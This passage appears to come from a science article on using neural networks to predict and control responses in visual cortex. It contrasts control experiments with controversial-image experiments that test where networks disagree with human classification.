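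Such control can succeed even if the class boundaries differ. The network only has to identify some changes that make the neurons respond more strongly, whereas a boundary depends on how the whole system weighs many responses against one another, including for images unlike any the network trained on. A network could correctly predict that adding a mane makes a picture more lion-like and still need more or less of a mane than people do to classify it as a lion.

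Researchers also choose images differently in the two kinds of experiment. In a control experiment, they choose changes that the network predicts will work, so they test its strongest predictions. Reznik and colleagues chose images on which at least one of two networks had to be wrong. Recording the cortex's responses to those controversial images would combine the approaches and show whether neural activity follows people's answers even when a robust network gives different ones, though researchers can use that network to partly control the activity.
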